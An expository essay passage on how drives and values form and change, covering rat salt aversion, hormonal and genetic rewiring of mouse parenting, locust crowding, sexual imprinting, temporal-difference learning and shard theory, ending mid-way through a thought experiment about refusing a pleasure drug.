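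*Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* (Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues, 2014) reports a much longer-lasting change. For 24 hours, the researchers gave one group of rats only a 2% salt solution to drink and another only a 0.9% solution, which is about as concentrated as body fluids. A control group drank water. A week later, each rat could choose between water and the 0.9% solution. The control rats strongly preferred the salt solution, as this breed normally does. The rats that had drunk the 0.9% solution had no preference, and those that had drunk the 2% solution preferred water.

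The rats in the 2% group still preferred water 35 days after the exposure. In further tests, they drank less salt solution than control rats did, even at concentrations as low as 0.0125%. They liked sugar water as much as the control rats did. Neither a day without anything to drink nor a day of salty food with water freely available had this effect on other rats. Each group had only six to ten rats, but the differences were large.

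Greenwood and colleagues suggest that the rats had acquired a taste aversion, like Garcia and Koelling's rats that avoided a sweet solution after falling ill. The 2% solution may have upset the rats' stomachs, though this is speculation. One earlier experiment counts against this explanation, because how much strong salt solution rats drank seemed to depend on its taste rather than its effects after swallowing.

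If the rats avoided salt only because they expected to feel sick, their value estimate had changed but not their reward function. Enough harmless experience of salt should then restore the preference. But rats that choose water rarely taste salt, so the aversion could last for weeks even if it would be easy to unlearn. Greenwood and colleagues note that nobody knows how long it lasts or whether it is reversible.

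They also injected rats with angiotensin II, a hormone that causes thirst and can increase the appetite for salt. When offered both water and salt solution, the rats in the 2% group still drank less salt solution and more water than the control rats. When salt solution was the only drink, they drank as much of it as the control rats did. This test does not settle the question, because the injection did not make the rats short of sodium.

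In a better test, the experimenter would first give the rats enough harmless salt solution to remove any expectation of sickness, then deplete them of sodium and compare them with equally depleted rats that had never drunk the 2% solution. If the first group still wanted salt less, the rule itself would have changed.

A taste aversion might also alter the reward itself. Zhang and colleagues include taste aversion among the events that can make a pleasant taste unpleasant. If that happened here, a day of drinking salt solution changed how rewarding salt was to the rats. The fixed part would then have to be a more general rule, that a taste followed by sickness becomes unpleasant. Garcia and Koelling's work independently supports such a rule, so it would not be an ad hoc addition to the theory. But a rat could have this rule without having a constant liking for salt.

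Greenwood and colleagues also found changes in gene activity in the hypothalamus, which Byrnes places in the steering subsystem. They gave other rats the 2% solution for a day and then returned them to water. A week later, the activity of some genes there still differed from normal. A day without water caused similar changes but had not altered the rats' preference for salt, so these changes don't explain the aversion. They do show that a brief experience can affect this region for at least a week.

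Earlier experiments that Greenwood and colleagues cite are stronger evidence that the rule can change. After several rounds of sodium depletion, rats drink more of a strong salt solution than before. This may be partly because they have learned how well salt relieves the shortage, but the researchers who study this effect suspect lasting changes in the brain areas that regulate salt appetite. Rats exposed to a high-salt diet before and shortly after birth also consume more salt as adults, whereas the same kind of diet after weaning reportedly has no lasting effect.

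## How development changes the drives themselves

The rule that determines how much a rat likes salt seems to stay the same, though there are some hints that repeated sodium shortages can alter it. Parenting in mice is a better case for studying a change in the rule itself, because experimenters can identify the cells that change when a mouse becomes a parent and prevent that change.

A male mouse may reverse his response to pups twice in his life. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes how young mice of both sexes suddenly start to care for pups between 14 and 15 days of age, even without relevant social experience. After puberty, most males attack or ignore pups, but they become caring again when they father a litter. Virgin females of laboratory strains often look after pups, but much less reliably than mothers do.

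### What pregnancy changes

In *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023) put pups in the cages of female mice and timed how long the females took to carry them to the nest. Virgins took 478 seconds on average, while females on day 18 of pregnancy, shortly before birth, took 40.

The pregnant females had met pups several times by then, so they might have improved through practice alone. Ammari and colleagues tested this with three further groups. Females that met pups only twice, once as virgins and once on day 18, also improved. Females that had never met a pup before day 18 showed the behaviour of late pregnancy too. Females without ovaries met pups repeatedly over a similar period and did not improve.

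These results are relevant to whether a new mother needs months of caring for her child before she starts putting it first. In mice, the change happens before birth and requires no experience of caring for pups. But experience can also produce it. Jamieson and Kohl report that repeated exposure to pups turns indifferent or even aggressive virgin rodents into reliable caregivers, and that this works in females without ovaries or a pituitary gland. Pregnancy also changes the volume of grey matter in women's brains, and these changes correlate with a mother's attachment to her infant, but we can't tell from such correlations whether pregnancy or experience matters more in people.

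To find where the hormones act, Ammari and colleagues used a virus to delete hormone receptors from neurons in the medial preoptic area (MPOA), a part of the hypothalamus, so that those neurons could no longer detect the hormone. Deleting the receptor for either oestradiol or progesterone didn't change how virgins treated pups, but it completely prevented the improvement during pregnancy. Deleting the receptor only from neurons that produce the signalling molecule galanin, about a fifth of the neurons in the region, had the same result. A control virus didn't prevent the improvement. The mice with deleted receptors made contact with pups as quickly as other mice, so they had not lost all interest in them, but they still parented poorly after giving birth.

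Oestradiol makes the galanin neurons quieter at rest and easier to excite, and both effects wear off after the birth. Progesterone makes the neurons grow more spines, the small outgrowths through which they receive signals, and gain more excitatory connections. These additions and most of the changes in behaviour were still there about a month after the birth, when hormone levels had returned to normal. Ammari and colleagues call the rewiring permanent, although a month is a short time on which to base that claim.

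The mother still behaved differently after her hormones had returned to their original levels, so by the test used for thirst, the rule had changed.

It is less clear that the rule concerns what she wants. A mouse might retrieve pups faster because she has become better at it, and Ammari and colleagues suggest that the rewired neurons encode the actions of parenting more efficiently. Other evidence connects the same neurons to motivation. In experiments listed in *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* (Tsuneoka and Funato, 2021), stimulating the galanin neurons' connections to a reward area in the midbrain made mice more motivated to interact with pups, while stimulating their connections to another midbrain area increased grooming. Female rats will also press a lever to get access to pups, and may press more for pups than for cocaine,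 as Jamieson and Kohl note. Measuring how hard the same mice will work for a pup before and after pregnancy would help to distinguish greater skill from greater desire.

### A signal that virgins cannot receive

Hormones also change a second group of neurons, near the MPOA, which become active when a mother meets pups but not when a father or a virgin does. In the preprint *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025) trace the difference to prolactin, a hormone plentiful in nursing mothers. Prolactin activates a protein that switches on the gene for the oxytocin receptor in these neurons. In virgin females the receptor is almost undetectable. When Logeman and colleagues applied a drug that mimics oxytocin to brain slices, the mothers' neurons became far more active and the virgins' did not respond.

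They also tested whether the mechanism affects behaviour. Deleting either the prolactin or the oxytocin receptor from excitatory neurons in this area made mothers slower to retrieve pups, but they groomed and crouched over the pups and built nests as usual. Virgin females with a prolactin receptor that was always switched on retrieved pups sooner than controls and crouched over them for longer. However, silencing the neurons in seven mothers had no notable effect on their care. Other pathways can apparently compensate, so a mother's motivation does not depend on any one of these changes.

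According to Jamieson and Kohl, food deprivation can make virgin female mice neglect or attack pups, because neurons that respond to hunger inhibit the medial preoptic area (MPOA). If a meal reverses this effect, it is a state-dependent preference, like the liking for salt. But hunger does not make virgin females attack pups if they have already been exposed to pups repeatedly, so experience has changed how hunger affects their treatment of pups.

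### From attacking pups to caring for them

Males change more dramatically. In the preprint *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave virgin male mice three pups each. About 39% of the males attacked the pups and 56% ignored them. Males that had mated and then lived with the female until three days after she gave birth all carried the pups to the nest. The pups were unrelated to them, so the fathers were not simply sparing their own offspring.

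In fathers, MPOA neurons that respond to oestrogen had more Trpc5, a channel protein that makes neurons easier to excite. When Li and colleagues deleted the Trpc5 gene from these neurons, about half of the fathers had significant difficulty retrieving pups. When they increased production of the protein in virgin males, the males retrieved and cared for pups. Stimulating the neurons in virgin males did not fully reproduce fathers' behaviour. Brief stimulation reduced attacks but did not produce retrieval, and long-term stimulation had only a modest effect.

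Logeman and colleagues found few differences in gene activity between fathers and virgin males in the MPOA neurons they studied. They point instead to a change in the vomeronasal organ, which detects chemical signals from other animals and responds strongly to pups in virgin males but not in fathers. The two preprints cover overlapping but different groups of neurons, so both could be right. Jamieson and Kohl describe the switch in males as far less well understood than motherhood.

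If the vomeronasal organ is responsible for the father's change, then the drive itself has changed, because as far as anyone can tell the organ's signal is part of what makes a pup something to attack. A defender of fixed drives might object that the father wants what he always wanted and only perceives the pup differently, as Clare changed her mind about Mass without caring less about God. But the signal does not seem to work like a belief about the pup.

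How long the switch lasts depends on the male's experience. In mice it takes about two weeks after mating, which suggests a slow change in the brain, and *Mating-induced prolactin surge is not required for subsequent neurogenesis in male mice* describes the resulting care as lasting while the pups grow up. *Killing behaviors in rodents* reports that male gerbils that had lived with a pregnant female but had never reared a litter did not kill strange pups one minute after an experimenter removed her. When she had been gone for one to three days, half of them did. None of the males that had already reared a litter went back to killing pups, even after three days. The female's presence restrains inexperienced males while she is there, but rearing a litter seems to change males permanently, or at least for longer than the test lasted.

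### Locusts in a crowd

Desert locusts that grow up alone avoid other locusts, and crowding makes them seek each other out. Rogers, Cullen and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid behavioural gregarization in the desert locust, Schistocerca gregaria entails synchronous changes*, reanalysed experiments in which researchers took locusts from families that had lived in isolation for three generations. They either crowded each one with about 50 others or kept it alone and stroked its hind leg with a paintbrush, in imitation of jostling. They then watched whether it approached a group of locusts behind a clear partition:

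| Treatment | Untreated locusts that approached | After 1 hour | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding | 16% | 47.5% | 55% |
| Stroking the hind leg | 23% | 47% | 60% |

Among locusts from colonies that had been crowded for over 20 years, 65% approached.

The change depends on serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. Researchers dripped serotonin onto part of the nervous system of isolated locusts, and 44% of them approached the group, compared with 17% of those that received salt water. In another experiment, a drug that blocks serotonin production largely prevented the effect of two hours of stroking. Of the treated locusts, 2 of 16 approached the group, compared with 13 of 21 controls.

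A rival group had argued that locusts become more active after a few hours of crowding but take days to become more attracted to each other. Faster walking alone could not explain the data that Rogers and colleagues analysed. They calculated that a locust that was solitary in every other respect would have to walk at 3.4 cm per second to reach the midpoint of their scale from solitary to gregarious, but the fastest group's median was only 2.4 cm per second. However, they were defending their own earlier work. They explained the rival result by suggesting that the two laboratories used genetically different locusts, which still needs a direct test.

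Crowding makes locusts seek each other out within hours, and this change, like thirst, can be reversed, but crowding also has slower and deeper effects. *Epigenetic remodelling of brain, body and behaviour during phase change in locusts* explains that colour changes over a lifetime, and that some changes in body shape take several generations to appear in full. The locust's drive to join others is therefore the first and most easily reversed part of a larger change.

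### Learning whom to court

In *sexual imprinting*, an animal's early companions determine whom it later tries to mate with. The ethologist Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise young male zebra finches. As adults, these males preferred to court Bengalese finches when they could choose between the two species. Many kept this preference even after living and breeding with a female zebra finch. Later work showed that a male's first experience of courtship can still alter the preference.

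Keith Kendrick and colleagues ran a similar experiment with mammals, exchanging newborn lambs and kids between sheep and goats. The males grew up to prefer the species of their foster mothers, and this preference persisted through years of living with their own species. The females' preferences were weaker and did reverse.

A zebra finch raised by zebra finches imprints on them too. His preference for his own species looks as if the genome specified it directly, and only fostering by another species shows that it did not. The pregnant mouse's hormones and the finch's foster parents both have effects that last after they are gone, but the finch has to learn about particular animals and the mouse does not.

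### Is the programme the fixed part?

Someone who believes that animals have fixed values can accept all of this evidence. Each of these animals has a reaction norm for its drives. In symbols,

R = N(g, E)

where g is the animal's genome, E is everything its surroundings have done to it so far, and R is the set of drives that results. Pregnancy, crowding and foster parents change E, and therefore R. They do not change N or g. On this view, the female mouse always had a programme for becoming a mother, and pregnancy merely put it into effect.

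But if E includes everything, the claim doesn't rule anything out, like a utility function that can depend on the day of the week. A defender of the claim has to restrict E to a few conditions named in advance, such as sex, age, hormones and experience with pups.

That restricted claim is much easier to test in mice than in people. Li and colleagues used an inbred strain whose members are almost genetically identical, so experimenters can test practically the same genome under different conditions as often as necessary. Many of the programme's predictions are correct. For example, virgin rats start to act like mothers when researchers give them the hormones of pregnancy. But the predictions are about probabilities. Virgin male mice with the same genome and housing may attack, ignore or occasionally retrieve pups, so either chance or some unrecorded condition plays a part in development. In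 locusts, E must also cover the surroundings of parents and grandparents.

An evolved programme can respond to an old cue in surroundings that no ancestor met. No locust's ancestor encountered a paintbrush, but the brush works because it touches the leg much as another locust would. The young finch in a Bengalese nest courts the wrong species because he follows what is presumably an old rule of courting birds like those that raised him. In both cases, someone who understood the cue could have predicted the result.

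Other cases are harder to predict from any evolved programme. The virgin male mice with extra Trpc5 cared for pups and also dived repeatedly to the bottom of water tanks without training. Li and colleagues suggest that exploring and escaping might help a father protect his offspring, but this is speculation, and chronic stimulation of the same neurons did not cause diving.

The virus in that experiment altered the cells' genetic content, as did Ammari and colleagues' deletion of hormone receptors, so g changed in both cases. An ordinary mouse's programme links pregnancy to better care. After the deletion, pregnancy no longer improves care, so the programme itself has changed in an adult animal. Hormones and experience don't change the programme, but genetic interventions can.

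Parasites and injuries also alter motivation outside the laboratory. *Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats. Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald reported in 2000 that infected rats lost their usual aversion to the smell of cats, and that some were drawn to it. Researchers disagree about whether the parasite evolved to have this effect or whether it is a by-product of brain inflammation. In either case, the rat's genome is intact and its ancestors were not selected to approach cats.

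Injury can suppress parental care or bring it out. Female rats with damage to the medial preoptic area (MPOA) stop retrieving and grooming pups, though they can still move and perceive more or less normally. When Logeman and colleagues temporarily silenced a group of MPOA neurons in seven virgin female mice, most of the mice attacked pups. Virgin males stop attacking pups and start caring for them when their vomeronasal organ is destroyed.

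We could count infection and brain damage as further conditions in E, but then the programme would once again cover anything that could happen to the animal. Excluding them because they interfere with the programme seems reasonable, since we don't learn what a clock is designed to do by hitting it with a hammer. But we would then have to distinguish the programme's proper operation from its failures, which depends on what the programme evolved to do. The fixed part is then a function that natural selection favoured, which some individuals may fail to carry out.

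### What "innate" runs together

Defenders of a fixed programme often call the drives it produces innate. The philosopher André Ariew proposed that a trait is innate to the extent that it is canalised. This definition is useful because it makes innateness a matter of degree that experiments can measure. A late-pregnant mouse's care for pups is canalised against inexperience, since she retrieves pups the first time she meets them, but not against the loss of her ovaries.

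However, the proposal gives odd results. A mouse without progesterone receptors in her galanin neurons treats pups much the same whether or not she has been pregnant. Her behaviour is therefore more canalised against pregnancy than a normal mouse's, but few people would call it more innate, because an experimenter caused it by damaging her cells.

Paul Griffiths has an explanation for why such cases seem odd. He argues that people combine three ideas when they call a trait innate: that it is typical of the species, that it is part of how the organism is meant to be, and that it is hard to change. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, so he recommends saying which one we mean. If we replace "meant to be" with an evolved function, and add independence from learning because many scientists have it in mind, the cases come apart as follows:

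| Drive | Typical of the species? | Evolved function? | Develops without learning? | Resists later change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mother mouse's care for pups | Yes | Presumably | Yes | For at least a month |
| A crowded desert locust's attraction to others | Yes | Presumably | Probably | No |
| A male zebra finch's preference for his own species | Yes | Presumably | No | Largely |
| An infected rat's loss of aversion to cats | No | Not for the rat | Yes | Uncertain |

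Mameli and Bateson, who counted the 26 properties, treat how often such properties occur together as an empirical question. If they usually did, the word "innate" would still be useful, because finding one property would give us reason to expect the rest. Four hand-picked cases can't tell us how often that happens, but they do show that a drive can resist change for years even though it depends on learning, and that a drive can develop without learning yet disappear when a crowd disperses.

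### How much of a value is left

A reaction norm is not itself a value, because it does not rank outcomes. A male mouse's norm includes attacking pups under some conditions and carrying them to a nest under others, but it does not rank either behaviour above the other.

The defender might answer that the mouse has a conditional value, to care for pups if he is a father, just as a person values water if she is thirsty. But a conditional value has to be present before the condition arises. Rats that had never been short of sodium approached the salt lever the first time they ran short, so they already had the rule. A virgin female mouse's brain lacks some of the connections and receptors that a mother's has, and oxytocin excites certain neurons in a mother but has no effect on them in a virgin. At that stage, she has only the capacity to acquire a mother's drive.

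The boundary between a temporary change in preference and a new drive is not sharp. The drugs that created the rats' appetite for salt worked overnight, the locusts took four hours to change, and the galanin neurons had already begun to change by day 10 of pregnancy. A practical criterion is whether the new preference outlasts the condition that produced it. By this criterion, mother mice and experienced gerbil fathers have acquired new drives, but sodium-depleted rats have not. The locusts' new preference may at first depend on the condition that produced it, as the rats' does, and become more lasting as the slower changes accumulate.

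If only the programme is constant, someone who knew all of it could predict what an animal will want after a given history, but could not use it to identify anything the animal wants throughout its life. Two brothers from the same inbred strain have practically the same programme. But if an experimenter puts a pup in each brother's cage, one who has fathered a litter will carry it to his nest, while one who has never mated may try to kill it.

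## How learned values arise and whether they become independent of reward

Fathering a litter rewires a mouse's brain, but people come to support a football club or care about justice through experience, not because of a hormone. A girl may first enjoy her father's club because she gets sweets and an afternoon with him at each match. If her loyalty would fade once the sweets and the company stopped, it may only be a prediction of those rewards. If it would survive without them, experience has given her a final goal that was not among her innate drives, and that goal might then persist whatever happened to her.

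### How a sound comes to predict food

The rule by which the mouse learned about cheese is a simple case of *temporal-difference learning*. A learner can correct a prediction by a later prediction as well as by a reward. The full rule is

δ = [r + γV(s′)] − V(s), and then new V(s) = old V(s) + αδ

Here α is the learning rate, as it was for the flies, and the discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

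Imagine a rat that hears a tone, then the rattle of a dispenser, and then gets food with a reward of 1. Both estimates start at 0. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the first five trials go like this:

| Trial | δ at the tone | New V(tone) | δ at the rattle | New V(rattle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
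| 5 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

On the first trial only the rattle gains value, because it does not yet predict anything when it follows the tone. From the second trial on, the tone gains value from the rattle. After ten trials the tone's estimated value is about 0.99, and a light that came before the tone would now gain value in the same way.

If the dispenser then runs empty, the estimates fall in the same order. The first empty rattle lowers V(rattle) from about 1 to 0.5 and leaves V(tone) unchanged. On the next trial V(tone) drops to 0.75, and both then shrink towards zero.

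Two activities can't keep each other valuable indefinitely without reward if the learner discounts future value. Suppose a chess player practises in order to win games, and wins games in order to practise with stronger players. Both activities have an estimated value of 5, and neither yields any reward. With γ = 0.9, δ = [0 + 0.9 × 5] − 5 = −0.5, so both estimates decline a little on every round. They stay at 5 only if the learner doesn't discount at all (γ = 1), which makes δ = 0. So if a person's love of chess lasts for decades, either chess still brings some reward, such as company or the satisfaction of curiosity, or this rule doesn't fully describe how she learns.

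Researchers also dispute whether brains store value estimates. Some propose that animals learn directly which action to take in each situation, using methods known as policy gradients. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that these methods are not really free of value. If brains don't store value estimates, past reward leaves a tendency to act rather than a prediction of more reward.

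### When a means becomes an end

A man might take up running to lose weight, then keep running after he has lost it because he enjoys it. This is an example of a means becoming an end in itself, an idea psychologists associate with Gordon Allport. Rigoli (2026) reviews the relevant experiments in *On the origin of the reward function*.

In one experiment, by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill, so the rats stopped valuing the sugar water. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue. The rats pressed it, though they would have had no reason to if they wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar water. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself and had entered the rats' reward function.

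A more ordinary explanation is that the rats had not yet updated the cue's value. They had learned that sugar water made them ill, but they had never seen the cue lead to sugar water they disliked. A temporal-difference learner would therefore still give the cue a positive value, as in the example of the mouse whose taste for cheese was dulled by a drug. Rigoli agrees that the value is left over from earlier learning, but argues that it counts as part of the reward function once the rat acts to obtain the cue. However, a value estimate that the rat has had no chance to correct is not yet a lasting tendency to favour the cue for its own sake.

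Another experiment that Rigoli describes shows how easily the two can be confused. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat their fill. When the lever no longer delivered food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When it did deliver food, the full rats stopped after a few trials. Their continued pressing in the first test therefore doesn't show that food had become an end for them regardless of hunger.

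Cues further removed from the original reward seem to depend on it less. Rescorla taught animals that one cue predicted food and then, without any food, that a tone predicted that cue. After he made the food unattractive, the animals no longer responded to the first cue but still responded to the tone. In similar experiments with electric shocks, rats that had lost their fear of the first cue still feared the second. This may be why a person can dread a street long after she has stopped fearing the dog that lived there. However, nobody has yet tested whether animals will work to obtain such a second cue after the food has lost its value.

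Even so, an animal that meets a cue again and again without food or any other innate reward eventually stops working for it. Rigoli points out that the animal may not have lost the value entirely, because conditioned responses such as salivation can come back in a new place or after a pause. Whether an animal's willingness to work for a cue also comes back is an open question.

Planning is hard, so selection may have favoured animals that treat some means as ends. A chess player can't follow every line of play to checkmate, so she aims for a strong position. Someone who treats money as worth having doesn't need to work out what she will buy with each coin. Rigoli suggests that acquired ends simplify choices in this way, but that an animal sometimes pursues a means that no longer leads to the end it once served.

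The experiments concern lights and tones, which are very different from abstract values such as justice. Rigoli suggests a possible way that people could learn such values from reward, though he stresses that it is speculative. A woman who has won approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to her parents might infer that these all show respect for tradition, and then seek to respect tradition in situations where nobody has ever rewarded her for it.

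Rigoli also proposes that people can adopt a goal just by watching someone else pursue it. In a 1961 experiment, Bandura and colleagues had children watch an adult attack a doll, who was neither rewarded nor punished for it. These children were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who had seen no such adult. Rigoli thinks they may have adopted the adult's apparent goal of damaging the doll. But they may only have learned that dolls can be hit. A more recent experiment on copying goals gives his idea little support, because reading about someone who wanted to earn money made people pursue money harder only if they already cared about it.

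### Can genes attach a value to an abstract idea?

A defender of innate values might say that nobody has to learn to fear death or to love their family, because natural selection attached those feelings to the relevant thoughts. Byrnes argued that the genome can't connect an innate reaction to a learned visual pattern. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, extended the point from looming shapes to values:

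1. People learn abstract concepts such as death, family and cheating during their lives.
2. Which neurons come to represent a concept depends on what a person experiences, so their location is unpredictable.
3. To make people fear death directly, the genome would have to build a circuit that responds when a person thinks about death and not when she thinks about something else.
4. That circuit would have to connect to the neurons that represent death, and the genome can't specify a connection to an unpredictable location.
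5. The genome therefore can't attach fear or reward directly to the thought of death, or to most other abstract thoughts.

The genome can connect circuits to the eyes, the tongue and the skin, because these develop in predictable places. It could build a detector for cute faces, for example, and connect it to a source of reward. Turner inferred that concern for other people develops from learning combined with simple rewards like this one.

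Premise 2 would fail if everyone's concept of a person ended up in roughly the same part of the brain. Turner responded by citing people blind from birth, whose brains use the visual areas for other things. Their concept of a person presumably forms somewhere else, but they care about people as much as anyone does. So either their concern has a different cause from everyone else's, or a circuit at a fixed location doesn't cause it in anyone.

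Several readers objected to premise 4, arguing that a circuit might be able to find a concept without having its address. One proposed that the genome could in effect store a few compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain had formed, connect to whichever neurons responded to them most strongly. It could pick out death in a similar way, as the thing that follows grave illness and leaves an animal unable to do anything. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope replied that concepts of death vary too much between cultures for this to work, and that children often have to learn that death is bad. He added that we don't need an innate aversion to explain why people dislike the prospect of death. Evolution certainly didn't prepare him for his arm turning into a balloon animal, but he would hate it because he can see that it would interfere with other things he wants.

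Other replies cited imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows almost any large moving thing nearby, which is nearly always its mother, and then learns to recognise her in particular. A crude innate detector has then attached a strong motive to a learned concept. Because the detector is crude, chicks sometimes imprint on humans. Turner accepted the example but not the conclusion. He argued that the genome can specify a detector for something the chick sees, but he could not think of a comparable detector for being cheated.

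Learned concepts may acquire value through their connections to older systems that control the body. Animals regulated their energy, avoided danger and found mates long before the cortex evolved. On this view, the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from the body, such as a racing heart or an empty stomach. When a person learns what an armed robber is, part of what she learns is how her body reacts to one. The concept is connected to the old fear circuits from the start, so the genome does not have to specify where in the brain the concept is stored.

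Turner agreed that older control systems matter and that his essay should have discussed them. But he asked what evidence there was that they give the genome access to abstract concepts, as opposed to concepts that always come with a strong bodily reaction. The objection seems fair. A robber makes the heart race, but it's harder to say which bodily signal distinguishes a just tax from an unjust one. (Turner put the probability that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3%.)

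One reader objected that political attitudes are partly heritable, so genes must influence them somehow. Turner agreed, but replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, and it is unlikely that anyone has genes for algebra. Genes could affect such traits by changing how fast a brain region learns or how its neurons first connect. Another reader suggested that it would be more informative to look for a gene that affects only how its carriers think about a specific subject, such as power. Such a gene would be evidence that genes can finely control an abstract value, though it would be hard to show that it had no other effects.

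Much of this disagreement is about the word "directly". Turner and his critics all think that genes influence what people come to value, and the bodily-signal reply describes an indirect way this could happen. If that mechanism works as reliably as a finch's imprinting, nearly everyone will acquire some of the same values. People would still have to learn these values, and a sufficiently strange upbringing could prevent them from doing so.

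### Dispositions left by past reward

Pope and Turner call their account of how values form *shard theory*. *Shard Theory*, an overview of their research programme, defines a *shard* as a computation in a brain or artificial network that steers behaviour and becomes active in particular contexts. When a shard leads to reward, it grows stronger and becomes more likely to activate in similar situations.

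*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing her smile triggers a reward in a man's brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit her or to tell a joke. Over time he develops a friendship shard, which inclines him towards plans that include her whenever something brings her to mind.

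Suppose the friendship shard adds 3 to the appeal of visiting her when he walks home past her street, but only 1 when he takes the bus and nothing reminds him of her. If his tiredness adds 2 to the appeal of staying at home, he visits her when he walks and stays in when he takes the bus. His preference changes with his route even though his dispositions stay the same.

A shard differs from a value estimate, which is a forecast of reward. The friendship shard came from reward, but it favours seeing the friend, and the man can act on it without expecting or even thinking of a reward. A learned value can be independent of reward in this sense, which is similar to Allport's idea. Reward still affects the shard after it forms, however. If the friend stopped smiling at him for good, the visits would no longer reinforce the shard, and we would expect it to weaken.

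The theory's critics have said that most of what is true in it is not new. One reader noted that it closely resembles an existing account of the lamprey, a primitive fish, in which brain regions that control fleeing, mating and feeding compete for the use of the muscles. The concept of a shard is also so broad that it seems to include a habit of biting one's nails in meetings, which is hardly a value. Even a sympathetic reader asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether neurons move between shards. Without answers, it is hard to say what observation would show that a particular shard had changed.

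Old values may also survive in how a person divides up her options. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, and she feels no guilt when she does. But she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans dinner, and still counts days from sunset. Someone who asked "spicy or mild?" might cook something else. Aronowitz argues that Masha therefore still values part of her former life.

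Aronowitz supports this with research on how people divide experience into events. In one study, French speakers tended to see a new event begin when a moving figure changed direction, while German speakers did not, in line with how their languages describe movement. Such divisions become part of long-term memory, and updating them whenever a person's values changed would take a lot of effort. As she acknowledges, nobody seems to have tested whether abandoned values persist in this way. Masha may also have kept only a habit of thought. The value has survived if she would take some trouble to keep meat and dairy apart, but probably not if she merely thinks in those terms.

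### Three answers to what people ultimately pursue

Learning theories explain how experience changes what people choose but leave open what the learning is for. De Font-Reaulx distinguishes two existing answers and adds a third.

**Innate reward.** On the first answer, people ultimately pursue the reward signal that food, sex and avoiding injury innately produce. Everything else matters because it predicts that signal. This view fits temporal-difference learning well. It is also close to the reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal, which Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count among the dogmas of reinforcement learning.

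The main objection is that the answer reduces love and science to elaborate ways of obtaining primitive rewards. Byrnes replies with the example of someone on hunger strike for freedom, who seems to be setting her ideals against her instincts. He asks why she cares about freedom and not about ironing the creases out of banknotes. If she says that freedom leads to something else, we can ask why she cares about that. In the end something has to feel good or bad to her, and he thinks that feeling must come from an innate drive.

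This is a good argument about where her concern for freedom came from. It doesn't show that she is starving herself to receive a reward signal, just as the fact that parental love evolved by natural selection doesn't show that parents are trying to spread their genes.

**Acquired goals.** The second answer is that a person's reward function consists of whatever she now wants for its own sake, which may include her children's happiness or a proof of the Goldbach conjecture. De Font-Reaulx attributes this view to Juechems and Summerfield (2019). Rigoli lists the same work among theories that typically trace incentives to evolution, so the label "acquired goals" may not fit it perfectly.

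This answer treats love and science as the final goals they appear to be, but it leads to a regress. Acquiring a new final goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning needs a standard of success. If final goals supply that standard, the learner must already have had one before she acquired her first. Rigoli's account of acquired ends could stop the regress, because the first goals would be innate rewards, and cues and other people's goals would be added later. De Font-Reaulx also raises an objection that is harder to answer, that calories and the Goldbach conjecture seem to play very different roles in a mind. Sugar can train an infant who doesn't know what sugar is, whereas pursuing a proof requires understanding what a proof would be.

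De Font-Reaulx argues that reward signals are evidence about a quantity the mind tries to increase, which he calls *basic value*. In his view, the mind learns about basic value from reward signals as it learns about distance from patterns of light on the retina. Basic value itself never changes, but a person can revise her estimates of it through reasoning as well as experience. For example, a woman who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though she hasn't tasted it.

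*Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, an essay with a similar view, applies this to a dish of ant larvae. Suppose a diner thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the dish is bad by her own values, and she then feels disgust. If bad food disgusts her 90% of the time and good food 10% of the time, the chance that the dish is bad rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

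But if she knows that insects disgust her 90% of the time whether they are good or bad, her disgust is no evidence either way, and the chance stays at 0.2. She may still feel queasy, but she has no reason to refuse the dish.

Lorell, who defends treating these signals as evidence of "real values", has asked what, if anything, those values correspond to in the world. De Font-Reaulx answers that basic value is whatever quantity regulates motivation in proportion to its size. In his example, Kurt tries to be as holy as possible, and we can explain everything Kurt does even if holiness doesn't exist.

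The comparison with Kurt is limited because holiness has some content of its own, so we can say in advance that Kurt will prefer prayer to theft. If basic value is merely whatever a person's motivation tracks, then everyone pursues it by definition, and it is as empty as a utility function that can depend on the day of the week. De Font-Reaulx can show that a learner's estimates will settle on the true basic value if its reward signals are right on average, but we could check that condition only if we could measure basic value independently of the signals.

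### Refusing endless pleasure

In a hypothetical case, a doctor offers Rosa a drug that would keep her in intense pleasure for the rest of her life. She would lie in bed, well cared for, and never think about her daughter again. Rosa believes that the drug works, but she refuses it.

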